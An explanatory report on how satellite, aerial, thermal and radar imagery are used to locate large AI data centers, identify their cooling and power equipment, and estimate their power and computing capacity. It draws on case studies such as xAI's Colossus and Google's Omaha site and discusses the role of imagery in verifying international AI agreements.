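# What satellite, aerial and thermal images reveal about large AI data centers

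## How AI data centers use power and what overhead sensors record

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, filled with chips specialised for training or running AI models. The largest can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Much of the equipment that brings in this electricity and removes the heat is outdoors, where satellites and aircraft can photograph it. Researchers and commercial analysts use the photographs to locate sites, follow their construction and estimate their computing capacity. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would also use images for the harder task of finding undeclared data centers, which their owners hide from other states or from inspectors.

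### The path of power and heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store no energy. The heat is released almost at once in the same room, and only a trace of the energy leaves the building as light in optical fibres. A hall that draws 100 MW gives off about 100 MW of heat, so the site needs cooling machinery on the same scale as its power supply.

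AI chips make the problem worse because operators pack them so tightly. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives the example of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, a cabinet that holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kW. It stands a little over 2 m tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. A typical rack in a data center for other work uses about 10 kW, which fans and air conditioning can handle. They can't keep the AI rack cool, so modern sites pump liquid coolant through metal plates that sit directly on the chips.

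AI data centers get their electricity from the public grid, an on-site power plant, or both. The developers of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, planned to start with on-site gas turbines and add a grid connection later. High-voltage grid power arrives at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Cables, sometimes buried, then carry the power to the data halls, the buildings or rooms that hold the computers. Diesel generators provide backup power if the main supply fails. Plans for one data center in Project Rainier, the Amazon venture that supplies Anthropic, include 238 of them.

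Heat travels the other way. Coolant carries it from the rack to a loop of water, which flows out of the hall. Two designs are common. In one, a water-cooled chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a second water loop that runs to a cooling tower, and the tower sheds the heat by evaporating some of the water. In the other, rows of small fans draw outside air over the refrigerant coils of an air-cooled chiller, which uses far less water. An operator can also discharge warm water into a river, though this can harm aquatic life and US law regulates it.

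Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers release vapour or hot air, so they have to stand outdoors, beside the building or on its roof. Gas turbines and diesel generators usually stand outdoors too, though a site that buys power from a distant plant will have no turbines. The computers are indoors, and water-cooled chillers usually are too. In the United States, substations are normally open yards, while operators in China often put them inside a plain rectangular building, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, adds that substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also be enclosed to control temperature.

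Amazon's standard data center building is an important exception to the rule about cooling. It has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less workable as chips draw more power in less space. That forecast is about commercial builders, who choose the cheapest adequate cooling, but an owner with a reason to hide a data center might accept a worse design.

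### Power, computing and the size of sites

Analysts describe a site's size by its IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone, and its total facility power, which also includes what cooling, power conversion and lighting use. Dividing total facility power by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Companies more often publish a PUE based on the energy used over a year or some other period. This figure tends to be slightly lower than the peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

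Because chips differ in performance, this report measures computing performance in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, or about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

Images of a data center's substation and chillers can help estimate its power, but estimating its computing capacity from them also requires a guess about the chips inside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power needs of 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, so a site with 10,000 of them would need about 12 MW of IT power. Total facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), so the whole site would need roughly 16 MW. If the owner replaced the chips with newer ones that do twice the work per watt, the site's capacity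 would rise from 10,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents at the same power, and the substation and chillers would not need to change.

Real sites also differ in computing capacity per megawatt. In December 2026 Epoch AI ranked the Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in the world by IT power, at 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, came second with 946 MW. But Colossus 2 had more computing capacity, about 1.11 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. That is nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Colossus 2 and fewer than 800 at New Carlisle. Amazon mostly installs its own Trainium chips, while Colossus 2 relies on Nvidia's.

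Epoch AI's list covers 96 sites, from under 50 MW upward, mostly in the United States. Their combined capacity is 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record IT power of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

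Epoch AI estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is at sites under 100 MW that no news story or database mentions, though probably few of their owners are trying to hide them.

### Optical, thermal and radar sensors

Optical satellites record sunlight that the ground reflects, so they produce nothing useful at night or through cloud. The main free source is Sentinel-2, a European Union mission. Its sharpest bands have 10 m resolution, meaning each pixel covers a square of ground 10 m wide. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced a data center in Ajman with a footprint of 100,000 square metres, which would fill about 1,000 pixels. One cooling-tower fan at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is 5.5 m across and covers about a quarter of a pixel. Sentinel-2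 can therefore record cleared land and new roofs, but it cannot resolve the equipment that distinguishes a data center from a warehouse.

Each Sentinel-2 satellite images a strip 290 km wide. The revisit time, the interval between chances to image the same place, is five days at the equator with two satellites and two to three days at mid-latitudes, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2 Mission Guide*. Clouds can make the wait for a clear image much longer. The mission aims to provide a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa, according to eoPortal, a catalogue of satellite missions.

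Commercial satellites reach resolutions of 30 to 50 cm. More than 1,100 pixels of 30 cm fit inside one Sentinel-2 pixel, and at this scale rows of generators and large cooling fans can be distinguished. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 cm enough to see a site's main features, though seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 cm. Vantor (2026), a US imaging company, says its satellites can return to the same spot up to 15 times a day and collect 3.5 million square kilometres of 30 cm-class images daily. It plans to add 40 cm satellites from 2027 and 20 cm satellites from 2029, and expects the enlarged fleet to revisit a place as often as every 15 minutes.

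With those figures, the satellites are better suited to watching known places than to searching the whole world. The satellites in Vantor's newest series, WorldView Legion, each cover a strip only 10 km wide when they look straight down, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. Photographing all of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land once would take more than 40 days at Vantor's full daily rate, even with no clouds and no other customers. It would also be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing a country the size of France once would cost about $8 million at the lowest price. It makes sense to start with the free 10 m images and then buy sharper ones of places that look suspicious.

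Aerial photographs can be sharper than satellite images, and a pilot can choose the time and angle. Epoch AI uses them to count cooling fans. In March 2025, a commissioned flight photographed the gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the number of turbines was disputed locally. Aircraft need a country's permission to enter its airspace, so they are poorly suited to observing what a government wants to hide.

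Thermal infrared sensors record the radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature. They work at night, but clouds block their view. Coarse thermal images are free. Pixels from Europe's Sentinel-3 satellites are about 1 km wide, so a data center's heat blends with that of the surrounding fields, roads and buildings. Thermal pixels from the US satellites Landsat 8 and 9 are about 100 m wide, and together the two satellites pass over a given place every eight days.

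High-resolution thermal images from orbit became a regular commercial product only recently. SatNews (2026) reported that HotSat-2, a satellite of the British company SatVu, began commercial service in June 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 m by day and night. It can record thermal video for up to a minute. A second satellite, HotSat-3, has since joined it, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) announced its first images in December. SatVu hopes to have ten or more satellites within two to three years, enough for up to 20 observations a day of its most important targets.

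Thermal images can show whether a plant is running, which an ordinary photograph of a finished building seldom does. For example, SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. A data center gives off its heat differently, through fans and evaporating water, and a thermal image records the temperature of surfaces rather than the megawatts of heat leaving them.

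Radar satellites send microwave pulses toward the ground and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Europe's Sentinel-1, whose data are free, has a resolution of roughly 5 by 20 m in its usual mode over land, and commercial radar satellites can resolve details smaller than a metre. Metal structures and sharp corners return strong echoes, which makes radar useful for spotting new construction in cloudy regions. Radar images do not show temperature, and they take more training to read than photographs.

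Two rates measure how well a method finds data centers in images from any sensor. The detection rate is the share of real data centers that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other buildings that it wrongly flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a search of 100,000 warehouses and factories produces 1,000 false leads. The 46% coverage of Epoch AI's list is not a detection rate, because the group starts largely from news and company announcements, favours big sites and leaves out most that opened before 2024. It also measures coverage in computing capacity, so one giant campus counts for more than dozens of small buildings.

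### The role of images in proposals for AI agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to know whether the others were complying. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Several groups have asked whether images could also help verify limits on AI, and they disagree about how much to expect.

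The most hopeful paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), compares ten methods and puts remote sensing first among those a state can use without the suspected state's consent. They expect satellites with sub-metre resolution to pick out specialised cooling units, and they call infrared "particularly promising" for concealed sites because the heat of so many chips is hard to mask. Their discussion of remote sensing gives no detection rate to support this. They also note that an owner could evade detection by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

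Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, they point out, whereas secret data centers are probably too easy to build or to hide among ordinary ones. They think searching for such sites is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part" of a verification system. A government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each, link them over long distances and accept some loss of efficiency. Each site would need only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite a 2023 estimate of around 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and a cluster inside one of those would add no new building to photograph.

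Scher and Thiergart allow that a search for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. By their figure for the H100, 50,000 chips draw about 60 MW. Epoch AI's remark that a data center's location is hard to hide concerns gigawatt campuses, so the two positions differ mostly over how large a site must be before an agreement needs to cover it. That threshold may fall as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability drops each year to about a third of what it was the year before.

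The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one of several layers of verification. It finds that optical images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also give images a minor role in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their six main layers of verification rely on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers and intelligence officers. They list satellite and aerial images, including infrared, among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider too narrow or too easy to circumvent to use alone. Images would be most useful for pointing inspectors to suspect sites, and less useful for detecting well-hidden facilities or training spread over many small ones.

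Baker and colleagues still see some value in a search that an owner can evade. A state that put its data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and people at that company could reveal the project. Building underground or inside a fake factory would take less specialised help, but would probably still cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open.

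## Recognising a data center in optical images

From above, a data center looks like a large roof with machinery around it, and the machinery is better evidence than the roof. Two guides explain how to interpret it. One is a 2026 study by a trained imagery analyst, published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the other is Epoch AI's description of how its staff find and examine sites. The guides agree on nearly everything, but the analyst had earlier labelled images for Epoch AI, so they are not fully independent evidence. Both draw mainly on American sites. The Federation's study covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the analyst calls the visual patterns guidelines, not strict rules, because layouts vary a great deal.

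### The main features

The data hall is usually the largest building in view. Its roof is flat or gently sloping, which makes it easier to install cooling equipment there. The roof is often white or pale to reflect sunlight. A roof that big is visible in free images at 10 m resolution, but a distribution warehouse has the same shape and often the same colour. The Federation advises looking at the edges of the building. If there are only trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse. Smaller buildings near the entrance or the car park are usually offices. Some halls are temporary structures. Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, combines the company's usual data halls with rented space and weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

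Cooling equipment takes more skill to identify. Cooling towers form rectangular blocks with large round fan openings on top, which sometimes appear as dark holes. A 5.5 m fan like those at Google's Omaha site is easy to see in a 50 cm image, where it spans 11 pixels. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with a grid of much smaller fans, 24 per unit at the Stargate campus in Abilene. A fan one metre across spans only two pixels at 50 cm and about three at 30 cm, where neighbouring fans start to merge. Epoch AI therefore prefers images of 30 cm or sharper, which let its staff count the fans and estimate a site's power from them. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, told 404 Media that this is why the group concentrates on cooling.

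Power stations, refineries and many factories have cooling towers too, so the towers alone do not identify a data center. Analysts can also confuse one kind of cooling unit with another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook a set of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which made its power estimate unrealistically high for the building. The group later learned what the units were.

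A sharp image sometimes shows whether the cooling is running. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade is in a different place in each colour and leaves coloured smears in the picture. Such smears helped convince analysts that the first building at a Huawei campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, was operating in June 2025 (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*). In March 2026 they saw condensed vapour above some of that building's cooling towers. They saw none above a second building, which still had a crane over it, and judged that it was not yet running at full capacity.

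Snow can also show which chillers are idle. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a December 2025 image of a site in Hebei province, where some chillers on two buildings appeared to have snow in their fan holes. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it. A building with idle chillers may still be in use, because operators install spare units and need less cooling in winter.

Backup generators appear as thin, pale rectangles in evenly spaced rows, usually along the walls of the data hall. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, though an exhaust stack may stick up. Many are about as big as a shipping container. A 12 m container covers roughly 24 by 5 pixels in a 50 cm image, enough to show its outline but little detail. Shipping containers and parked trailers therefore look similar, so an analyst has to identify generators by their regular spacing and position beside the hall.

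A row of generators may also be the main power supply. *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* (Simon, 2026) describes DataOne's partly completed AI data center in Vineland, New Jersey, which has 62 gas-powered generators the size of truck trailers. At least 45 were running when a drone with a thermal camera flew over. An ordinary photograph would have shown the generators but not whether they were the main supply or a backup.

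On-site gas turbines are larger than backup generators. They stand in rows, all facing the same way, and their upright cylindrical exhaust stacks look like circles from directly above. Turbines in an image may belong to a neighbouring power station rather than the data center.

An open substation is a flat grey yard full of thin metal structures. An analyst looks for gantries (steel frames that hold up the equipment and wires), transformers (large boxes) and busbars (metal strips that carry current). The frames are so thin that their shadows can be easier to see. A switchyard looks similar but has no transformers, because it reroutes power without changing the voltage. Sharper images also show the power lines and pylons that lead to the yard. The cables from the yard to the data hall may run underground, so an image does not always show which building a substation serves.

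The 50 cm benchmark of the Federation of American Scientists applies to all of these features except the small chiller fans.

### Why the combination matters

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. Other large buildings rarely need all three. A warehouse uses little electricity for its size and gives off little heat, so it doesn't need a large substation or long rows of fans. A factory may well have a substation and cooling towers, but most factories can stop production during a power cut and don't buy generators to cover their full load. Likely exceptions include computer chip factories, which use a lot of power, need constant cooling and lose valuable work if the power fails.

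Data centers that run websites or store files also have the three features, so the combination doesn't distinguish them from AI data centers. To tell them apart, analysts look at how much cooling a building has. At the Huawei campus in Hohhot, for example, builders began clearing land for all three zones in October 2023. Epoch AI judged that the west and south zones later received enough cooling for AI work and that the north zone did not.

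Neither guide measures how often the combination misleads an analyst. A proper test would give analysts unlabelled images of data centers, warehouses and factories and count their mistakes. The rule is based on experience with sites that the analysts had mostly learned about from other sources.

A real AI data center can also lack one of the three features. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power, which would mean fewer visible generators. A site that starts on its own turbines may not get a substation until later. An analyst who required all three features would miss some of the most important sites.

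### Differences between countries

Substations in China are often enclosed, which hides one of the clearest signs of a data center, but the cables coming out of the substation building can still reveal it. A September 2025 image of Alibaba's site in Zhangbei showed a large substation connected to transmission lines. Epoch AI took this and the newly installed chillers as evidence that three buildings were operating.

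Backup generators may be under cover too. At the Huawei campus in Hohhot, they stand in an enclosure in front of the data hall, so the usual row of thin rectangles is missing.

Construction can also follow a different order. The Federation of American Scientists' sequence of building stages puts roofs and outer walls before cooling equipment. But the Chinese company VNET is building a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where chillers were installed first. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a February 2025 image in which five buildings had chillers but no finished roofs. Someone used to American sites might think those buildings were closer to opening than they were.

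In the United Arab Emirates, a white-roofed building near Khazna's site in Ajman holds the local utility's power station. Heat is one reason to put electrical equipment indoors. According to the Federation's study, some operators also do it to reduce noise, or because they use gas-insulated switchgear, which surrounds the live parts with an insulating gas and can fit inside a building. So an enclosed substation is not in itself a sign that someone is hiding something.

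### Colossus in Memphis

xAI's first Colossus data center shows how analysts combine these features, and how much they depend on other information. The company moved into a former factory of the appliance maker Electrolux, so the building itself looks like what it used to be. The Federation of American Scientists worked from an image taken on October 19, 2025. The main building has a large footprint, a central position and a flat white roof, but the study's author concedes that it might not be recognisable without the equipment around it.

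That equipment included both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, a mixture that the study calls unique. The mixture was temporary, and the October image shows the site partway through replacing its chillers with cooling towers. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, workers had removed some of the chillers and added large cooling towers by September 2025, and had disconnected or removed all the chillers by February 2026.

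The image also showed rows of pale backup generators and 12 gas turbines. The author identified the turbines by their exhaust stacks, their square grey air filters and nearby shapes like mushroom caps. Cleanview, a data company, also counted 12 turbines in an image from May 2026. It identified the model as one that produces about 16.5 MW, for a total of roughly 198 MW. To the west was a car park, and south of it an unpaved lot with white containers, probably for storage or construction. The containers stood away from the hall and shared the lot with vehicles, which helped to distinguish them from generators.

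In July 2024, the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), published a satellite image with labels for an existing 8 MW substation northeast of the building and a planned 150 MW substation to the northwest. The October 2025 image showed a third substation to the southeast. It was about as large as the northwest one, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

MLGW (2025) reported that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the first new one. A second new substation was under construction to supply another 150 MW. The utility's total of 300 MW is close to the 308 MW total from the image-based figures.

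This test is less demanding than it seems. The utility's report came out on May 5, 2025, more than five months before the image was taken, so the answer was already public. The estimate also relied on a similar substation next door with a known capacity, which an analyst would not have at an undeclared site. Finally, xAI had asked for 150 MW in each of its two power requests, so the comparison does not show the transformers' maximum capacity.

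The old substation shows the problem with judging by size. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, an earlier fact sheet, describes a plan to raise its capacity to 50 MW by adding circuit breakers, but xAI was drawing only 8 MW from it in May 2025. An analyst could not tell from the area of the yard which figure to use. The Federation's author accepts that exact estimates may not be possible from images.

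A finished substation may not be supplying power, either. In September 2025, the third one looked complete but not connected to the building. Construction was still visible in its yard on October 19, the date of the image in the Federation's study. Epoch AI first saw red cables running from it to the data hall in an image from February 2026. Cleanview, using the May 2026 image, agrees that the substation was complete by then and puts the site's grid supply at 300 MW.

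The surroundings make it harder to tell which equipment belongs to the data center. According to MLGW, the industrial park also contains a gas-fired power station, a steel company and a wastewater plant. Before xAI arrived, the building was an Electrolux factory served by the northeastern substation, so an image from those years would also have shown a big flat-roofed building with a substation beside it. The cooling units, generators and turbines were installed with the computers.

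### Finding Amazon's buildings in Madison County

The analysts knew where to look for Colossus, but Epoch AI had no address when it searched for an Amazon site in Mississippi. It had first learned of Amazon data centers in the state from the *New York Times*, and its staff then read that some were in Madison County.

Epoch AI began with a wide view of a county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, its researchers found buildings that could be data centers. They compared a sharp aerial photograph of these buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The buildings matched, so Epoch AI added the site to its list.

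Each step relied on something that might be missing for a hidden site. The news report had already narrowed the search to Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres, roughly one five-thousandth of the area of the United States. Bare soil stood out because the project was new. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, and a site that had been finished for years, or one inside an old factory, would have had no such patch. The comparison worked because Amazon repeats its designs, but an owner who wanted to avoid recognition could choose a different one.

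Madison County is an example of what a search can achieve with a good starting point, but Epoch AI does not say how often such searches succeed. When one fails, Epoch AI's staff use AI tools to look for permits and other documents, which often contain a more precise address.

The site has since grown into a major AI data center. An image from October 2025 confirmed that five buildings had all their cooling equipment and backup generators, and Epoch AI estimates their IT power at 284 MW. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* concludes that four buildings at a second Amazon campus, in nearby Ridgeland, were operating by May 2026, because their outer structures, backup generators and most of the landscaping looked complete. Epoch AI still lists the type of cooling at both campuses as unknown.

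Known sites can also lead to others nearby. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Epoch AI's staff came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites. This search also started in a small area where they had reason to expect data centers.

### Fiber routes

Data centers normally need fast outside connections, but the fiber-optic cables that provide them are hard to trace in optical images, so following cables is a poor way to find an unknown site. Crews often bury long-distance cable in a narrow trench beside a road or railway, then fill the trench in. A trench half a metre wide spans fewer than two pixels in a 30 cm image and a twentieth of a pixel in a free 10 m image. It may show as a line of bare soil until plants grow back, but a new water pipe, gas pipe or power cable leaves the same kind of line.

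Equipment huts are easier to see. They hold amplifiers, which boost the light signal as it weakens along the cable. A truck brings the finished hut and a crane lifts it onto a pad, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7 The Unsung Connectors of Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). One speaker compared a hut to "a mini-data center" in the middle of nowhere, with space for 17 to 200 racks. But every long-haul route has a string of these huts, whether it serves data centers, cities or the exchanges where networks meet, so a hut shows that a cable passes by but not who uses it.

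Signs of fiber installation may do little to reveal a large cluster split among several sites, even though the sites would need fast links between them. The Fiber Broadband Association's speaker said that the cables often contain 864 strands, but a cable with many strands can go into the same sort of trench as one with few. The owner could also rent strands in a cable already in the ground. In that case the only new digging might be a short trench from the road to the building, which would be hard to distinguish from the other construction work.

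Neither the Federation's study nor Epoch AI's guide lists fiber as a feature to look for. No published study appears to have tested whether analysts can find data centers, or tell them from other buildings, by tracing fiber routes in images.

### Confirming known sites and finding unknown ones

The Federation's author gives several reasons why images are better for confirming known sites than for finding unknown ones. Even a very large data hall may look too generic to pick out, and smaller data centers can fit inside existing commercial or industrial buildings. Recent sharp images are expensive, and free ones are often old. A finished site also changes little from month to month. Cars in the car park show that staff are probably there, but they don't distinguish a data center from most other workplaces.

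For a known site, the analyst can check an uncertain reading against permits, company statements, ground photographs and utility records. The Memphis substation estimate depended on such sources. A search for unknown sites has to begin with the roofs and yards alone, and the other sources become useful only after the analyst has found a candidate.

Some researchers doubt that images reveal much even about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from satellite images. According to the study, optical images cannot show the chips, but they can verify construction and visible outdoor equipment independently of the owner, and support a broad estimate of capacity.

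The study's two case studies are Ajman and Colossus, both of which the public already knew about. A machine-written summary, gentic.news' *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, reports that the Federation used satellite images to find 37 new AI data centers with a total capacity of more than 48 GW, but the study contains no such finding.

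## Estimating power and computing capacity from cooling equipment

Because nearly all of a data center's electricity becomes heat, the size of its cooling equipment is a clue to how much electricity its computers can use. Epoch AI has published a method that estimates power from cooling equipment and then chips from power, so an error in the power estimate carries over into the computing estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a comparable model that also uses satellite images, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, it sells the model to companies and keeps the details private.

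### From fans to megawatts

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling, because a cooling tower and an air-cooled chiller of similar size remove very different amounts of heat. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fan diameter and the floor area of each unit.

Epoch AI puts these measurements into a regression, a formula fitted to known examples. Its staff collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's rated capacity rises with its visible features. The formula for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula. The relationship makes physical sense because more fans or wider ones move more air, which carries away more heat.

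The regression gives the capacity of one unit. The next formula converts it to IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights. Its capacity is therefore larger than the IT power but smaller than the total facility power, so the overhead is a number between 1 and the peak PUE. One more step gives the power of the whole site:

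Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Unless it has evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. These defaults draw on published averages, including 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW in an Uptime Institute survey and 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025. For a site with 100 MW of IT power, the estimated total is 120 MW with the lower default and 140 MW with the higher one.

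### The cooling towers in Omaha

A building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these numbers, or about 30 MW per tower.

Epoch AI could check this result because a permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute equals one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 BTU per hour or 4,396 watts. The towers' nominal capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The model's estimate was 0.6% lower.

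This is a good result, but it tests only the cooling capacity. The convention also assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower. If it cooled by half as much, the same flow would carry half the heat. The permit therefore confirms the nominal size of the towers but provides little information about how much heat they remove on a given day.

The step from cooling to IT power looks much less certain. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW, so an estimate from the image and formula alone would be more than twice the published figure. *Google Omaha* doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps Google installed spare towers or left room for chips that use more power.

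### From megawatts to chips

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can calculate the power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip is an AI server's power divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes each chip's share of the power used by memory, networking and ordinary processors. The IT overhead is the ratio of all IT power to AI server power. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the NVL72 rack. The group trusts this calculation, which uses the number of chips, more than the one based on cooling, but companies seldom disclose how many chips they have.

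At the Stargate campus in Abilene, the developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 MW. That is 2.06 kW per chip, or 1.8 kW excluding IT overhead.

For most sites Epoch AI has to run the calculation the other way:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

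Here chip power is the rated power of one AI chip, and the server overhead is the ratio of a server's total power to that of its AI chips. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other chips, it replaces the two overheads with a single factor of 1.74. With that factor, a 79 MW building in Omaha would have about 45 MW for its chips, enough for 45,000 chips at 1,000 watts each or 90,000 at 500 watts.

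The last two formulas convert chips into the common unit:

Performance = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak rate of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that rate, which applies only with sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic. Most AI work can't use sparsity, so Epoch AI halves the advertised figures. Product names can also cause twofold errors. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, and an NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips. In Epoch AI's experience, people who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, but a reader could easily think they mean 100,000.

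The hardest part is usually identifying the chip type, which no image shows. Epoch AI infers it from a database of which companies own which chips, and assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mixture of two generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. The database takes some of its figures, including those for xAI, from Epoch AI's work on data centers, so Epoch AI uses only the independent parts to avoid circular reasoning.

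Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity for Google's buildings in Omaha depend heavily on which chips it assumes they contain. It gives all the buildings the same power but assigns newer chips to the later ones.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
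| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first. If Google had filled the third building with the same mix of chips as the second, the estimate of its computing capacity would be more than double the true figure, even if the power estimate were exactly right.

### How accurate the power estimates are

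Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and it calls its estimates for both near-perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's estimates with other reference values, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. Those estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values.

However, Epoch AI had earlier reported differences of up to a factor of 1.5. It says that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model, partly on the reference data. The range of 77% to 118% therefore shows how well the model fits sites that were used to tune it. A fairer test would use sites set aside before tuning.

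Epoch AI's more cautious figure is that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value should be between about 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. This would be accurate enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 500 MW one. But if an agreement limited sites to 100 MW, an estimate of 120 MW would not prove a violation.

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions such as fan speed. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The Federation of American Scientists says that fan speed cannot be determined from the images it considers, so Epoch AI has to choose typical values.

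The same study reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and finds this consistent with the announced 300 MW. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the range would have fitted an announcement of 250 or 450 MW just as well.

### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI tries to offset these errors by combining sources. For Abilene, it had six estimates of total facility power per building, from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity, and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The estimates ranged from 5% below that figure to 29% above it.

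In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with a combined 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This matches the IT power behind the figure above. But Crusoe had already reported 103 MW per building, so Oracle's statement supports the companies' own figure more than it supports the cooling model.

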